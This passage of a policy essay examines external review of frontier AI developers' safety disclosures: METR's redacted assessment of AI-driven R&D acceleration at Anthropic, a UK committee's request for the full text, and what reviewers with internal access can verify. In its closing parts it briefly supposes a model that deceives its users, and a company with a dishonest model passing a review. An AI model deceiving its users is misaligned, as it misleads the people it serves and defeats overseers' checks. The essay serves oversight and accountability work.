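METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several estimates support or qualify that judgement.

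| What METR estimated | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall rates that would not have surprised the team | About 1.3 to 3 |

Brinsa reports that most of the other assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate was therefore still imprecise after eleven weeks of access. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

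### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted text, reports that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were also redacted.

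METR had secured the right to disclose when Anthropic used this power and whether a finding depended on the hidden material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than an unexplained gap, because readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust. In a passage Brinsa quotes, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

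Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press story that Brinsa cites. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Cotra compared the published assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra could make this comparison because the policy contains a number and METR had published a comparable one. She had to rely on METR for the second condition, that AI was a plausible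 cause.

In late November a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't share the redacted material. She accepted that this made verification hard, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to request a confidential copy by 11 December.

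Byrne has the better argument about publication, since fear of helping competitors doesn't justify withholding a document from people who have agreed not to publish it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt whether a committee of politicians could keep technical secrets or interpret training metrics. The UK AI Security Institute, which already tests Anthropic's models, could do both. STREAM recommends the same kind of confidential sharing for dangerous details about biology.

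### Liability, access or paperwork

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, published commitments are enough to start with, provided there are penalties for breaking them. SB 53 improves on a voluntary promise in one clear way, because a company that quietly abandons its published framework now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment.

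But the threat works only if someone can detect the breach. Anthropic's public sentence in August drew an informed challenge because METR had seen the private version. This supports the view that outsiders need deep access, at least for claims about models that the public can't use. Anyone who can query a released model can test a claim about it, such as how often it drops a correct answer.

Even one reviewer's access to one company varies greatly. METR had already found in the spring that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One criticism in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR based the updated review on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text, so the review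 seems to have improved the disclosure before anyone threatened a fine.

By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They could judge only whether the argument's conclusions would follow if its facts were true. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Both reviews count as external, so a disclosure item that asks only whether an outsider reviewed the report gives readers little information. The item would need to cover what the reviewers saw, which requests the company refused, who paid them and who could alter the text.

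Sceptics have plenty of evidence that disclosure can become paperwork. OpenAI answered all twelve items of California's training-data law in about 270 words, and the health department found no proof that anyone had used its labels. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) draws on decades of work in sustainability reporting, where companies also tend to describe their programmes and practices. It favours the accountants' test, under which a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. By that test, the 1.97 figure was material for anyone deciding whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

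Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of such reports but came to think that Anthropic was voluntarily revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in its August report. He adds that this assumes the company is not silently omitting the worst of it, which only a reviewer with access can check.

### What a reviewer can and can't repair

A reviewer with internal data can identify false or missing answers, but vague answers are harder to fix because they may be true.

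| Item | Published answer alone | After a review with internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of AI-driven progress | "Less than 2" fits 1.2 and 1.97 | Constraining, if the reviewer can publish a figure |
| Results of risk tests | Depends on the details given | Constraining, if the reviewer can see all the runs or repeat them |
| Compliance with the framework | Readers can rarely check | Constraining for specific promises only |
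| Reasons for redactions | Almost any company could write "trade secrets" | Constraining, if the reviewer can disclose whether the hidden evidence matters |
| Incident report | A short description | Constraining, if the developer kept the logs |
| Safety goals and principles | Empty | Still empty |
| Names of responsible managers | Empty | Still empty |
| "Low" risk, with no definition | Empty | Still empty |

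The last three answers remain uninformative because nobody doubted that they were true. A reviewer could confirm that a company wants its models to be honest and that a named manager is in charge, but a company with a dishonest model could pass the same check. A "low" risk rating is only slightly more informative. A reviewer can agree or disagree with it, as METR did, but readers learn what "low" excludes only if the company or the reviewer ties it to a number or an observable event.

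The review also has to cover the behaviour that readers care about. METR had its deepest access to Anthropic when studying how fast the company was improving its models. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Training metrics and interviews were suitable evidence for the pace of improvement, but a reviewer who wanted to know whether a model deceives its users would need to run the model or read a large sample of its conversations.
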